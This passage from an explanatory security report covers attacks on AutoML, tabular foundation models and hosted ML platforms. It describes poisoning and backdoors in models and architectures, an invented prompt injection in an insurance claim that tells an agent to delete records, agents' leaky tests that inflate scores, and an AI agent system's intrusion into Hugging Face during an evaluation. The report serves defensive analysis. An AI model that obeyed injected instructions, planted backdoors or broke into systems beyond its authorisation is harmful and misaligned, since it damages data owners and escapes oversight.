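The pretrained models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost. STG was the hardest to fool on all three datasets, but XGBoost scored higher than STG on unaltered records in each. A tool that chose between these two models by those scores alone would have picked the one that was easier to fool every time. The researchers took both tree models from a benchmark that had tuned them with 100 rounds of hyperparameter search, so an automatically tuned tree model would probably perform similarly.

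The comparison may still favour the tree-based models, because only the search half of the attack works on them. The search may also have stopped too early. When Djilani and colleagues extended it from 50 to 200 rounds, the pretrained models' scores on phishing addresses fell by more than half.

An attacker with less information did worse. On loan records, an attack using a copy of TabPFNv2 with only a tenth of the victim's context left the real model with a score of 46.0%, compared with 9.2% when the copy had the exact context. Keeping the context secret therefore helps, although an attacker with 10,000 rows from the same source still lowered the score to 32.6%. Attackers can also use pretrained models to develop attacks on other models, without having to train a model themselves. Records altered to fool TabICL lowered the random forest's score on intensive-care patients from 49.3% to 27.7%.

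Djilani and colleagues tested two defences. Retraining TabPFNv2's weights on attacked records raised its score for loans under CAA only from 9.0% to 12.0%. The second defence, their new method, keeps the weights unchanged and replaces rows in the context with attacked versions that keep the correct labels. This raised the score to 41.2% for loans, 69.4% for phishing and 51.5% for intensive care, with little effect on unaltered records.

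The new defence needs a strong attack to generate those rows. When CAPGD alone generated them, the score for loans reached only 14.7%. Some conventional networks also did better after adversarial training, including TabTransformer, which kept 69.9% on loans.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared an evasion attack with random noise of the same size on two collections of network traffic. On one collection, the attack changed up to 38.5 percentage points more of XGBoost's predictions than noise did, and up to 38.0 points more of the predictions of TabPFN-2.5, a newer version of TabPFN. With the largest changes, however, noise fooled TabICL almost as often as the attack did, so a model this sensitive might also fail on faulty measurements. The attack could change any column freely, so some of the records it produced may not correspond to traffic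 that anyone could send.

### A single false row

Poisoning can require little data. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, took records that a model classified correctly and added an exact copy of each, with the wrong label, to the labelled rows. Across 30 datasets, one copy changed 53% of TabICL's predictions for the targeted records and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies changed almost all of the predictions, while copies with correct labels changed almost none.

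Conventional models trained on the same rows varied widely. One false copy changed 98.7% of the random forest's predictions, 52% of those of CatBoost (another form of boosted trees), and 1.8% of those of logistic regression. The forest's result is probably due to how it samples rows. Each tree trains on $n$ rows drawn with replacement from a table of $n$ rows, so the chance that a tree sees the false copy is

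$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^n\approx 0.63$$

A fully grown tree trained on the mislabeled copy gives an identical record the same wrong label, and 63% of the trees are trained on it, which is enough to decide the vote. Logistic regression fits one formula to the whole table, so a single row hardly changes the formula. A user's exposure to this attack therefore depends a good deal on which model the tool selects.

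Ordinary tests would miss the damage, because the two pretrained models' AUC on other records changed by at most 0.001 on average. The attacker needs write access to the table, but the insurer in the earlier fraud example would create false rows by accident, since its records list missed fraud as honest.

The false row affects a conventional model only after the next training run, but it affects a pretrained model that reads live data immediately, and the attacker can delete the row after the prediction. However, an exact copy is easy to find if someone checks for duplicates before each prediction. Alparslan also found that a genuine duplicate with the correct label protected a record from a single false copy.

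Nassiri and colleagues planted a backdoor in the context by changing 10 of its 2,000 rows. They set a few columns to ten standard deviations above the average and labelled those rows harmless. On one dataset, malicious traffic with the same values then passed as harmless 95.9% of the time with TabPFN-2.5 and 99.7% with TabICL. A simple check for extreme values would probably catch this trigger. XGBoost was unaffected only because they trained it on clean rows, so the result doesn't show that tree-based models resist backdoors.

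An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context did much less harm. Nassiri and colleagues chose rows that closely resembled the opposite class for up to a fifth of the context, and accuracy did not fall systematically.

### What predictions and settings reveal

A pretrained table model takes its users' labelled records as input for every prediction, and its outputs can reveal whose records they are. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) tested membership inference on TabPFN with five datasets. An attacker who saw only predicted labels had an AUC of 0.55, little better than guessing. An attacker who saw the probabilities had an AUC of 0.73. An attacker who could also add false rows reached 0.96, and correctly identified 75.4% of the people in the context while wrongly naming 1% of those who were not.

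Wahdany and colleagues propose replacing the private records with artificial ones. Several copies of the model, each with a different part of the private data, vote on labels for the artificial records, and the method adds random noise to the votes. A privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, limits how much one person's record can affect the result, and smaller values give stronger protection. Average balanced accuracy fell from 76.7% without protection to 71.2% at $\varepsilon=10$ and 55.6% at $\varepsilon=1$. Guessing would score 50% on these two-class datasets, so the model was of little use at $\varepsilon=1$.

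Tuning can also leak information about the training data, because the best settings depend on it. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) illustrates this with a small classifier trained on 40 artificial points. Adding a few outliers changed which setting scored best, so someone who learned the chosen setting could tell whether the outliers were in the data. The example is contrived, and the paper acknowledges that a single setting can carry only a little information.

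*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that every use of private data can in theory increase leakage, but that few experiments have measured how much tuning adds. An AutoML search may use the same records hundreds of times, and it is unclear how much this reveals in practice. For a hospital that offers predictions online, the predicted probabilities are probably a greater risk than the model's settings, which outsiders seldom see.

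## Tampering with the search data or the architecture

An attacker can also interfere before anyone trains the model. An architecture search depends on a dataset and a list of allowed operations, and either may come from a stranger. Many users skip the search and download a finished architecture, often with trained weights. Retraining a suspicious model on clean data replaces the weights but keeps the architecture, so a weakness in the architecture can survive.

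### Poisoned search data

Someone who controls part of the data that DARTS searches on might be able to steer which architecture it chooses. Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*. They assumed an attacker who fully knows the search method and puts altered images on websites where the victim collects training data. The images keep their correct labels, and the alterations are meant to be invisible to a person.

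They first measured how bad the result could be by reversing the search objective, so that DARTS looked for structures with the highest loss. After ordinary training, the resulting networks averaged 93.46% accuracy, compared with 97.20% for the normal search and 96.88% for structures drawn at random from the same search space. The worst one had no convolutions in its main cell and consisted almost entirely of pooling, which has no weights and so can't learn. Even searching for the worst structures therefore lowered average accuracy by less than 4 points, which limits the damage poisoned data could do.

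Next, they altered images so that each would push the search away from convolutions and towards pooling and skip connections. The victim ran DARTS on the poisoned data and then trained the chosen network on clean data, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the architecture. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

| Change to the search data | 1% of images | 5% of images | 10% of images |
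|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images, designed against one network | 97.03% | 97.26% | 97.12% |
| Altered images, designed against six networks | 97.07% | 97.07% | 97.18% |
| Random noise | 97.15% | 97.19% | 97.06% |
| Random wrong labels | 97.05% | 96.20% | 96.37% |

The carefully designed images did no more damage than random noise. Mislabeling 5% or 10% of the images did more damage and lowered the average below that of random choice, so the victim would have done better without a search.

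Coalson and colleagues give two main reasons why the subtle attack failed. The altered images were fitted to the attacker's own copies of the network, but the victim's search started from different weights. The clean images, at least 90% of the data, also kept steering the search towards useful operations. Wrong labels avoid both problems because they make the task contradictory, whatever weights the search starts from. The worst network from a mislabelled search had one convolution, and all its other links were skip connections. DARTS may have chosen skip connections because they add little error of their own.

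The experiments measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the mislabelled searches also produced networks that are easier to attack. The worry is reasonable because replacing skip connections with convolutions made DARTS networks harder to fool in the tests described earlier.

Most victims would search and train on the same data, so the wrong labels would also damage the weights. An attacker with that much access could poison the finished model and ignore the search. The experiment also covers only one search method and one dataset. Coalson and colleagues expect methods derived from DARTS to resist their subtle attack too, but they did not test any.

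### Useless operations in the search space

Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021), in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, attacked ENAS by tampering with its list of operations rather than the data. In ENAS, a controller network proposes structures and learns from their validation accuracy. The attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's data or task, but must be able to change the search software or its settings.

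The added operations were useless or harmful. One passed its input on unchanged, two roughly reversed the effect of a convolution, and one erased 90% of the values it received. Adding a few of them had little effect because the controller learned to avoid them. With one copy of each convolution-reversing operation added, the test error was 24.25%, slightly below the 25.33% of the untouched search.

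The attack therefore relied on quantity. If the list has $n$ genuine operations and the attacker adds $q$ copies of a bad one, a controller that starts by choosing at random picks the bad one with probability

$$\frac{q}{n+q}$$

When 300 copies are added to five genuine operations, the copies make up about 98% of the total. With 300 copies of the erasing operation, the test error rose to 82.07%. A mixture was more efficient, raising the error to 65.55% with 20 copies of each of the four operations, or 80 in total.

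Even without tampering, the error was far above the 2.76% of a fully trained DARTS network, probably because Wu and colleagues scored candidates that shared weights during the search. The figures are therefore better evidence of damage to the search than to a finished product. A model that misclassifies four in five images would also fail its first accuracy test. Anyone who opened the list would see hundreds of duplicates, although a code-free tool may not let its users open it. An attacker who can edit the search software could probably use that access in ways that benefit them more.

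### An architecture chosen because it is easy to attack

An attacker would find a network more useful if it worked normally and failed only when the attacker wanted it to. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) used architecture search to look for such a network. In their attack, called EVAS, the attacker publishes only an architecture. The victim trains it on clean data, and the attacker later sends it inputs containing a trigger to make it fail.

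The trigger is not a fixed patch. A second neural network, the generator, produces a different one for each image $x$:

$$\tilde{x}=x\odot(1-m)+p\odot m$$

Here $p$ is a pattern, $m$ is a mask, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern replaces the original pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0.

The attacker wants a structure against which such a generator learns easily, whatever weights the victim ends up with. Training every candidate would take too long, so EVAS scores untrained networks by $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how the generator would learn. A low ratio means fast learning. Among 900 random architectures, those with low ratios were much easier to attack, but the ratio had little to do with accuracy on ordinary images, so a structure can be unusually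 vulnerable without performing badly.

Pang and colleagues compared one EVAS architecture with ResNet-18 and two random architectures from the same search space. The table shows how often the models assigned triggered images to the attacker's chosen class.

| Architecture | CIFAR-10, generator fitted to the trained model | CIFAR-10, model retrained afterwards | CIFAR-100, generator fitted to the trained model | CIFAR-100, model retrained afterwards |
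|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAS | 81.51% | 64.57% | 60.97% | 49.47% |
| ResNet-18 | 59.73% | 31.15% | 53.53% | 44.39% |
| Random I | 53.21% | 39.72% | 42.41% | 35.80% |
| Random II | 47.04% | 45.02% | 47.17% | 39.24% |

The best-known result is the 81.51% success rate in the first column, but the same method succeeded against ResNet-18 59.73% of the time, so the malicious architecture added about 22 points and the generator accounts for the rest. The test also gave the attacker more access than the scenario allows, because the generator was trained against the victim's finished model.

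The retraining test is closer to what someone who downloads an architecture would face. The researchers kept the generator fixed, gave the network new random weights and trained it again on clean data. On CIFAR-10, the success rate against EVAS fell to 64.57%, but the rate against ResNet-18 fell further, and the gap grew to 33 points. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 5 points. The generator was also trained on the same dataset as the victim's model, and an attacker may have no data similar to a hospital's private scans. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers tested only one EVAS architecture and did not report how much results varied between runs.

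"Backdoor" may be too strong a word for this, because the generator worked to some extent on every network in the table, including those nobody had tampered with. EVAS looks more like a way to find networks that are easy to evade. The distinction may not matter much to the victim, because accepting the architecture still makes an attack more likely to succeed. Pang and colleagues suspect that certain combinations of small and large convolutions create shortcuts for recognising triggers. Rearranging those convolutions changed the success rate from about 50% to about 90%, but they had not established why.

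Two standard backdoor detectors missed the weakness. Both look for a single trigger that works on every image, and EVAS has none. Pruning neurons that were rarely used and then training a little more on clean data left the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at 72.56%. If the attacker could also poison as little as one in 10,000 of the images used for that extra training, the rate could reach 100%.

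The EVAS architecture's main disadvantage for an attacker is its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, which was 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 71.54% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96.10% and 78.10% for ResNet-18. A tool that tried both and kept the more accurate one would have rejected EVAS. The attack works only if the victim accepts the architecture on recommendation or compares it only with other networks from the same search space.

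### Backdoors wired in by hand

An attacker can also build a trigger detector directly into the network. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, describe a simple form of this:

$$\tilde{\phi}_i(x)=\phi_i(x)+s\,T(x)$$

Layer $i$ normally computes the values $\phi_i(x)$. The detector $T(x)$ equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a fixed set of numbers that pushes the network towards the attacker's goal. Without the trigger, the extra term is zero and the model behaves exactly as it should.

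*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early backdoor built into the architecture of an image classifier. The classifier had an added connection from the input image to a late layer, with a detector that reacted to a tiny black-and-white checkerboard. The detector had no trainable weights, so training could not easily remove it. On CIFAR-10, the network was 80.2% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 81.4% without the backdoor. With the checkerboard in a corner, accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as random guessing.

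They then tested whether backdoors survive a change of task. A defender discarded the network's weights and retrained it to recognise faces. This removed two conventional backdoors, which are stored in the weights, but not the one in the architecture. The retrained model identified the people in the sample photographs as Will Smith whenever the checkerboard was present. With this version, the attacker could not choose the wrong answer in advance. A modified version allowed this with 100% success, but it needed an odd-looking output layer that a reviewer would spot more easily.

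Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to use DARTS to find such a backdoor automatically. The effect was too weak to matter, and a little more training removed it. They blamed the search space, whose operations were too simple to form a detector. EVAS avoids this problem because its generator adapts each trigger to the network, so the network doesn't need a detector for a fixed pattern.

Later designs are much more precise. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) builds detectors for any pattern the attacker chooses and describes 12 types of backdoor. On CIFAR-10, all 12 worked every time without reducing accuracy. Networks trained with and without a backdoor from the same random starting point ended up with bit-for-bit identical weights. An accuracy test can't reveal a backdoor like this, but the backdoor does leave traces that EVAS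 doesn't, typically about nine extra lines of code and 5% more running time.

In July 2026 Briglia and colleagues extended the idea to vision-language models, which handle images and text together. Their trigger is text, which can include a character that looks like an ordinary letter but has a different code. They find $s$ by comparing the model's average internal values on prompts with and without the content the attacker wants. The backdoor could corrupt answers about images, insert harmful content into generated pictures and bias search rankings. Services often reuse the same text component, so one tampered copy could affect all of them.

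### What people download

Langford and colleagues describe three common ways to obtain an architecture: loading it by name from a model library, copying its code from a public project, or downloading a trained model that comes with its own definition. People rarely edit these architectures, because small changes can hurt performance unpredictably. Published versions of the same network also differ for innocent reasons. For instance, the ResNet-18 in one popular library doesn't match the original paper, so an unfamiliar line of code is weak evidence of tampering.

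In one example, a camera system reads number plates on a private road. A driver who wants to avoid detection uploads a tampered network to a public library. The system's builder downloads it and trains it further on local photographs. The system then misreads any plate with a certain sticker beside it, and no amount of retraining fixes this.

A malicious file can do more harm than a malicious architecture. Some model formats can carry program code that runs when the user opens the file, which gives the attacker access to the computer as well as the predictions. Langford and colleagues also mention attackers who registered abandoned model names on Hugging Face, a large public repository, so that programs loading a model by its old name would receive the attacker's version. In late 2022, many users had to reinstall PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, because a test release included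 a compromised dependency. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that models carrying malware were found on Hugging Face in February 2024.

Backdoored architectures are harder to find in the wild. According to Childress and colleagues, a scanner from the security company Protect AI checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face in about six months. It raised 352,000 warnings about 51,700 models, and some of these warnings concerned suspected architectural backdoors. The totals cover every kind of unsafe or suspicious finding, so they are not a count of attacks, and no public analysis had shown that any of the suspected backdoors could be triggered. Malicious code in downloaded files is better documented and probably more pressing for most users.

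Non-experts are exposed to backdoors because a tool, an AI agent or a provider chooses the pretrained network for them. An automated image tool may download a network without showing its origin, and an agent may choose one because its description fits the request. Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider's checks. The user still sees a good accuracy score, because these attacks are designed to preserve it. Tree models trained from scratch on a spreadsheet avoid this risk. Pretrained models for tabular data are also downloaded, but these backdoor studies tested only models for images, or for images and text.

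### Whether a specialist would notice

Langford and colleagues tested this with 11 computer science students, including five undergraduates and five doctoral candidates. The students first chose between pairs of networks without knowing that some had backdoors. They picked the backdoored network in a third of the pairs that included one, and based their choices on coding style, simplicity and familiarity. Students who remarked on a malicious component quickly dismissed it.

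The students then learned that backdoors might be present and had two minutes to inspect each network. They found the backdoor in about 37% of cases, often with little confidence, and also suspected something in 40% of the clean networks. Two minutes is very short for code that can run to thousands of lines, and the researchers call the results anecdotal. Childress and colleagues wrongly describe the participants as professional reviewers.

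Larger models are probably even harder to check. Briglia and colleagues argue that detection is difficult in simple networks and more so in vision-language models, because these combine several modules. The student study is small, but it gives little reason to think an expert would catch a hidden branch by reading the code, especially without a warning.

Langford and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Bard, tested in January 2024, outperformed the students at finding the backdoors. Current models are far more capable and could probably check a downloaded definition in seconds. A careful reviewer can also narrow the search, because a detector that survives retraining needs data whose meaning the attacker can predict without knowing the weights. This is usually the raw input or the final output, which only a few parts of a network handle directly.

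None of this would expose an EVAS architecture, which consists of ordinary operations arranged in an ordinary way. The only way to find its weakness is to attack the trained model and compare the result with other networks, and almost none of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had tested a model that way. A specialist's more realistic advantage is knowing, before inspecting anything, which publisher to trust and downloading the official version. A non-expert could do the same if the tool showed where each part came from.

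## Hosted services and AI agents that build models

A cloud AutoML service saves its customers from choosing, installing and running software. In return, they hand over their data and accept the provider's default settings. People who use an AI agent also accept whatever code it writes. In both cases, an attacker can break into the system that builds or runs the model, and so may not need to fool the model itself.

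### What a hosted service holds

Suppose the hospital manager uploads the admissions spreadsheet to a hosted service, which saves it in cloud storage. A training job, a program on the provider's computers, reads the file and writes the finished model back to storage. A prediction program then loads the model and answers requests from the clinics. If the records are in the hospital's own database, the service also needs a password or key to fetch them. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* lists the credentials that a workspace in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning can hold, including keys to file storage and logins for three kinds of database.

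Each program runs under a service account, a software identity with its own permissions. Providers create many of these accounts automatically and often give them broad access. An attacker who gets code to run inside a program can use everything the program's account can access.

An attacker who controls one part of a hosted service can use it to reach others. Control of the training job gives the attacker access to the data and perhaps to the hospital's database. An attacker who controls the stored model can also get into the prediction program, because models are often saved in Python's pickle format, which can run code when a file is loaded. The prediction program may be able to read other models in the same project. An attacker who copies a model this way can run white-box attacks on it in private, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the model's gradients to find small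 input changes that cause errors.

### Flaws in the Google, Microsoft and Amazon platforms

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated two such routes in Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, describes a training job whose service account had far more access than the job needed. A user with permission to create such jobs could read every storage folder in the project and every table in its data warehouse.

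The other route started with a malicious model, which Unit 42 deployed in its own test project. Unit 42 found that the prediction program's account had read-only access, which was enough to copy every other deployed model in the project. The copies included the extra weights that Google stores when a customer adapts a language model, although Google's website had disabled the export button for those models.

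*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a flaw in Google's Python software for Vertex AI that let an attacker start an attack from outside the victim's project. When the user did not name a storage folder, the software built a name from the project's identifier and region, so an outsider could predict the name and create the folder first. The software checked that the folder existed but not who owned it, and sent the model there.

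The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Google's service read it. In Hadad's test, a program made the swap automatically in 1.4 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, it sent the attacker credentials for reading other deployed models and listing the names of the victim's data tables. The attack worked only if the default folder did not exist yet and the user had not chosen another, as is the case for many first-time users.

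In Azure Machine Learning, the weak point was the storage that held the scripts. Orca Security created a user who could write to that storage but had no other access. This user could replace a script and make the next scheduled job run any code. By default, the code could act with the permissions of the person who had created the computer it ran on. In the test, that person owned the whole cloud subscription, so the restricted user became an owner too.

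NetSPI found a similar route through notebooks, the documents in which analysts write and run code. Another flaw, which Microsoft has fixed, gave even read-only users the storage keys needed for this attack. STAR Labs' *Azure Machine Learning* (2025) lists a flaw in the same service, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, that let a user gain extra permissions. The entry records an official fix and no exploitation.

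Amazon SageMaker's Python software signed each model with a secret key so that the prediction program could detect swapped or altered files. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) explains that the software left the key in plain text among the model's settings. Someone in the same account who could read those settings and write to the model's storage could sign a malicious file. One component also loaded models without checking for a signature.

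The same mistake turned up elsewhere in SageMaker. thenote.app's *Security Findings in SageMaker Python SDK* summarises an earlier bulletin about a signing key exposed through training jobs. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) described another exposed key, in the definitions of automated pipelines. Amazon's fix for the newer version of the software makes signatures with a private key that stays on the user's computer. The matching public key can only check signatures, so reading it doesn't help anyone forge one.

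Hadad's attack needed no access, while the SageMaker flaws required an account that already had some permissions. An attack from a colleague's account may be unlikely in a small clinic with one user, but one stolen password could be enough in a hospital group where dozens of people share a project.

### Attacks on real platforms

Researchers found most of these flaws through testing, but people have also carried out real attacks on machine-learning platforms. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reports attacks through MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking training runs and models. The attackers used a critical flaw to make the MLflow server send requests to internal addresses, which let them steal credentials.

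In July 2026, an intruder gained access to internal datasets and service credentials at Hugging Face, the model repository. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the intrusion from start to finish, and that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. According to Elastic, the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited the program that processes uploaded data. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the intrusion during a security evaluation. The case shows that a malicious dataset can compromise a platform that processes it, but it isn't evidence that criminals already use this method.

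Criminals were probably behind many of the break-ins of October 2026. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine platforms that had disclosed incidents that month. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) put the total at 14 by early November. Most of these companies host programmers' applications and do not sell AutoML, but they store customers' keys in much the same way as AutoML services do.

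The attackers mainly wanted keys to paid AI models, which they could use or resell. In one case Infobae describes, someone tested a stolen key within 30 minutes, waited, and then made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. That case and a similar one together cost an estimated $100,000 or more. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports bills of up to $1 million in other attacks.

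There is much less evidence of theft from customers' models. Fireworks AI, one of the 14 platforms, said an intruder had reached keys in a limited number of accounts, but it found no sign of access to models, training data or queries. In one of the attacks Help Net Security describes, however, the intruder also searched a company's data warehouse for passwords and sensitive columns. A hospital whose key is stolen could receive a large bill before it discovers that patient data has also leaked.

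### Stealing a model through its paid interface

Some thefts need no flaw in the platform. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a paying customer could copy models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, an early AutoML service, just by asking for predictions. Their simplest attack worked on logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the input columns into a probability $p$. The calculation also works backwards:

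$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

The attacker chooses the inputs $x$ and sees $p$, so each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A model with $d$ columns has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to find them. Suppose a model scores applicants on two columns. It returns 0.50 when both are 0, 0.73 when only the first is 1, and 0.27 when only the second is 1. The left side of the equation, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, is then 0, about 1 and about −1, so $b=0$, $w_1=1$ and $w_2=-1$. A loan model with 28 numerical columns would need 29 queries.

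General results rule out exact recovery of an arbitrary model, but logistic regression is easy to recover because its formula is known and its weights can be calculated from its outputs. Tramèr and colleagues also copied decision trees and neural networks. Hiding the predicted probabilities made copying harder, but they could still extract useful models from labels alone.

This carries over only partly to what non-experts build today. A stack of sixty models from AutoGluon has no short formula to solve, so an attacker would get only a rough copy, as in Pang and colleagues' tests. But a hosted service still sells the predictions an attacker needs, and the provider may see nothing odd about a customer who pays for a few thousand of them. A flaw like those in ModeLeak would be worse, because it would let an attacker take the model itself without any queries.

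### What changes when an agent does the work

An AI agent that writes and runs its own training code can work inside a hosted service or on the manager's own computer. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested agents on 75 past data-science competitions, and the best one earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. Agents have improved greatly since then, so that figure is only a starting point.

Security work gives a more recent idea of what automated systems can do. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, cites a 2025 competition in which AI systems searched large open-source programs without human help and found 54 of 63 planted flaws, plus 18 previously unknown ones. An agent that can do this can probably also train a tree model on a spreadsheet, but this doesn't establish whether the model is safe to use.

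#### Instructions hidden in the data

An ordinary AutoML tool such as AutoGluon only counts the words in a text column, so it can't follow instructions written there. A language model receives both the data and its user's request as text, and can follow instructions in the data as if they came from the user. The NIST taxonomy calls attacks that use this weakness indirect prompt injection.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent prints a few claims to see what the columns contain. One claimant has written in the description field that the analyst should treat all claims from a certain garage as test records and delete them. An agent that obeyed would remove those claims, including any known fraud, and the model would learn nothing about the garage. This form of data poisoning needs no access to the training labels.

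The attack works only if the agent reads that row. If the agent looks at five random claims out of 100,000, the chance that it sees a single malicious one is 0.005%. The chance is higher if it looks at the newest claims or searches for unusual ones, since an attacker can submit a claim that is recent or unusual. The example is invented, and current agents may refuse such an instruction, but the attacker loses little by trying and can put the same text in many claims.

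#### Permissions

The harm a misled agent can do depends on what it is allowed to access. Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, examined Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a malicious tool and used it to obtain the credentials of the agent's service account. By default, that account could read all the storage in the customer's project. An agent that needed only the admissions file could therefore also read every other file stored there.

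The default settings also listed Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive among the services the agent might contact, and customers couldn't edit the list. The agent could not read anyone's mail without a further permission, which Google did not grant by default. Unit 42 still considered the list a risk, since someone might grant that permission later without realising how much access it gave the agent.

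Shparaga and Hasson (2026) had reached the same service account two months earlier in *Double Agent*. They started with an account that could update an existing agent but not read its stored conversations. They added malicious code to one of the agent's tools, which gave them access to the conversations and the project's storage. They also found that a user with only viewing rights could take full control of the main computer in a Vertex AI cluster, and from there read and change stored data.

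#### Insecure code

An agent also writes new code for each request, and the person who asked may be unable to read it. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, tested this with code for office tasks. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three Python scripts each: one to collect product prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. They ran each request once because they expected a non-expert to use the first version that worked.

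All nine scripts worked, but Claude Code, the AI tool that reviewed them, reported vulnerabilities in every one. Removing duplicates left 17 types of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three platforms. The price collector, for instance, would fetch any address it was given, including one inside the company's network. The file sorter would move files to any folder named in its settings, so someone who edited the settings could choose where files went.

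The study supports a weaker conclusion than its headline result suggests. The researchers told the reviewing tool to list at most five problems per script, and it listed exactly five every time, for a total of 45. A tool asked to find problems may keep listing them until it reaches the limit. Nobody checked the findings by hand or tried to exploit them, and they include untidy code as well as serious vulnerabilities.

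The limit also makes the platforms look more alike. Each had three scripts with five findings per script, so each had exactly 15 findings before duplicates were removed, regardless of the quality of its code. Kahn and Hastings concluded that the risk depends on the task, not the platform, but one run per task isn't enough to establish that. Their reference for ChatGPT also names GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026.

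Most importantly, the study looked at automation scripts, not machine-learning pipelines. Some of the same problems could well appear in pipelines, since a training program also reads files from outsiders, fetches data from web addresses and saves results to folders. But the study did not test whether agents load model files safely, protect a prediction interface or keep patient records out of their logs.

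Larger studies make it likely that the underlying problem is real. Ghanem cites a formal analysis of about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. He also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. For a non-expert, that false confidence could matter more than the flaws, because it removes the reason to ask for a review.

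#### Scores that are too good

An agent usually writes its own code for testing the model too. AutoGluon splits data into training and test rows with the same code for every user, and many people have checked that code. An agent may write new code for this step and get it wrong. For example, if one patient has four admissions, a careless split puts some in the training data and some in the test data. The test score can then be too high because the model was trained on records from the same patient.

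Test data can also leak through repeated use. Suppose an agent tries 50 models, all with a true accuracy $a$ of 80%, and keeps the one that does best on $n=200$ test rows. Luck alone spreads their scores out, and if the models make independent errors, the highest score will on average be about

$$a+2.25\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}=0.80+2.25\times0.028\approx0.86$$

The factor 2.25 is the average number of standard deviations by which the largest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean. The manager would see an accuracy of 86%, but the model would still be right only 80% of the time. With 2,000 test rows, the reported accuracy would be about 82%. Models trained on the same data make similar errors, so the actual gap would be smaller, but an agent can try far more than 50 versions overnight, which would widen it.

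An inflated score is a security problem because it is often the only evidence a non-expert has that a model works. The manager might have asked for a second opinion at 80% but not at 86%. A leaky test can also give a higher score to a model that relies on a column an attacker controls, just as an ordinary test did with the timestamp in the ransomware data. Testing on rows that the agent never sees would avoid the inflation, if someone other than the agent sets those rows aside.

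### Whether central fixes are enough

A good argument for hosted services is that the provider can fix a flaw once for everyone. The hospital manager is unlikely to read security bulletins, and with a hosted service may not have to. The disclosures show how well this has worked. In the last column, "none reported" means the disclosure does not describe attackers using the flaw.

| Weakness | Provider's response | What customers had to do | Use by attackers |
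|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI training jobs and models (Unit 42, 2024) | Fixed both flaws | No repair, though Unit 42 advised limiting who can deploy models | None reported |
| Azure scripts in storage (Orca Security, 2025) | Called it intended, but later made jobs run from a saved copy of the code | Limit write access and switch off a default login setting | None reported |
| Vertex AI clusters and agents (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026) | Called it "working as intended" | Restrict users' permissions | None reported |
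| Agent Engine's default access (Unit 42, March 2026) | Rewrote the documentation | Create a service account with fewer permissions | None reported |
| Vertex AI model uploads (Hadad, June 2026) | Released fixes on 31 March and 15 April | Install version 1.148.0 or later | None seen |
| SageMaker signing keys (AWS, May 2026) | Released fixed versions | Upgrade and rebuild existing models | None reported |
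| SageMaker pipeline keys (AWS, September 2026) | Released fixed versions | Upgrade and update existing pipelines | None reported |

The "none seen" for Hadad's flaw comes from The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Customers had to make repairs themselves for all the flaws except ModeLeak. In those other cases, the weakness was at least partly in software on the customer's computer or in default permissions that the provider did not fully change. If a customer upgraded SageMaker's software but didn't rebuild old models, those models could still have contained the exposed key.

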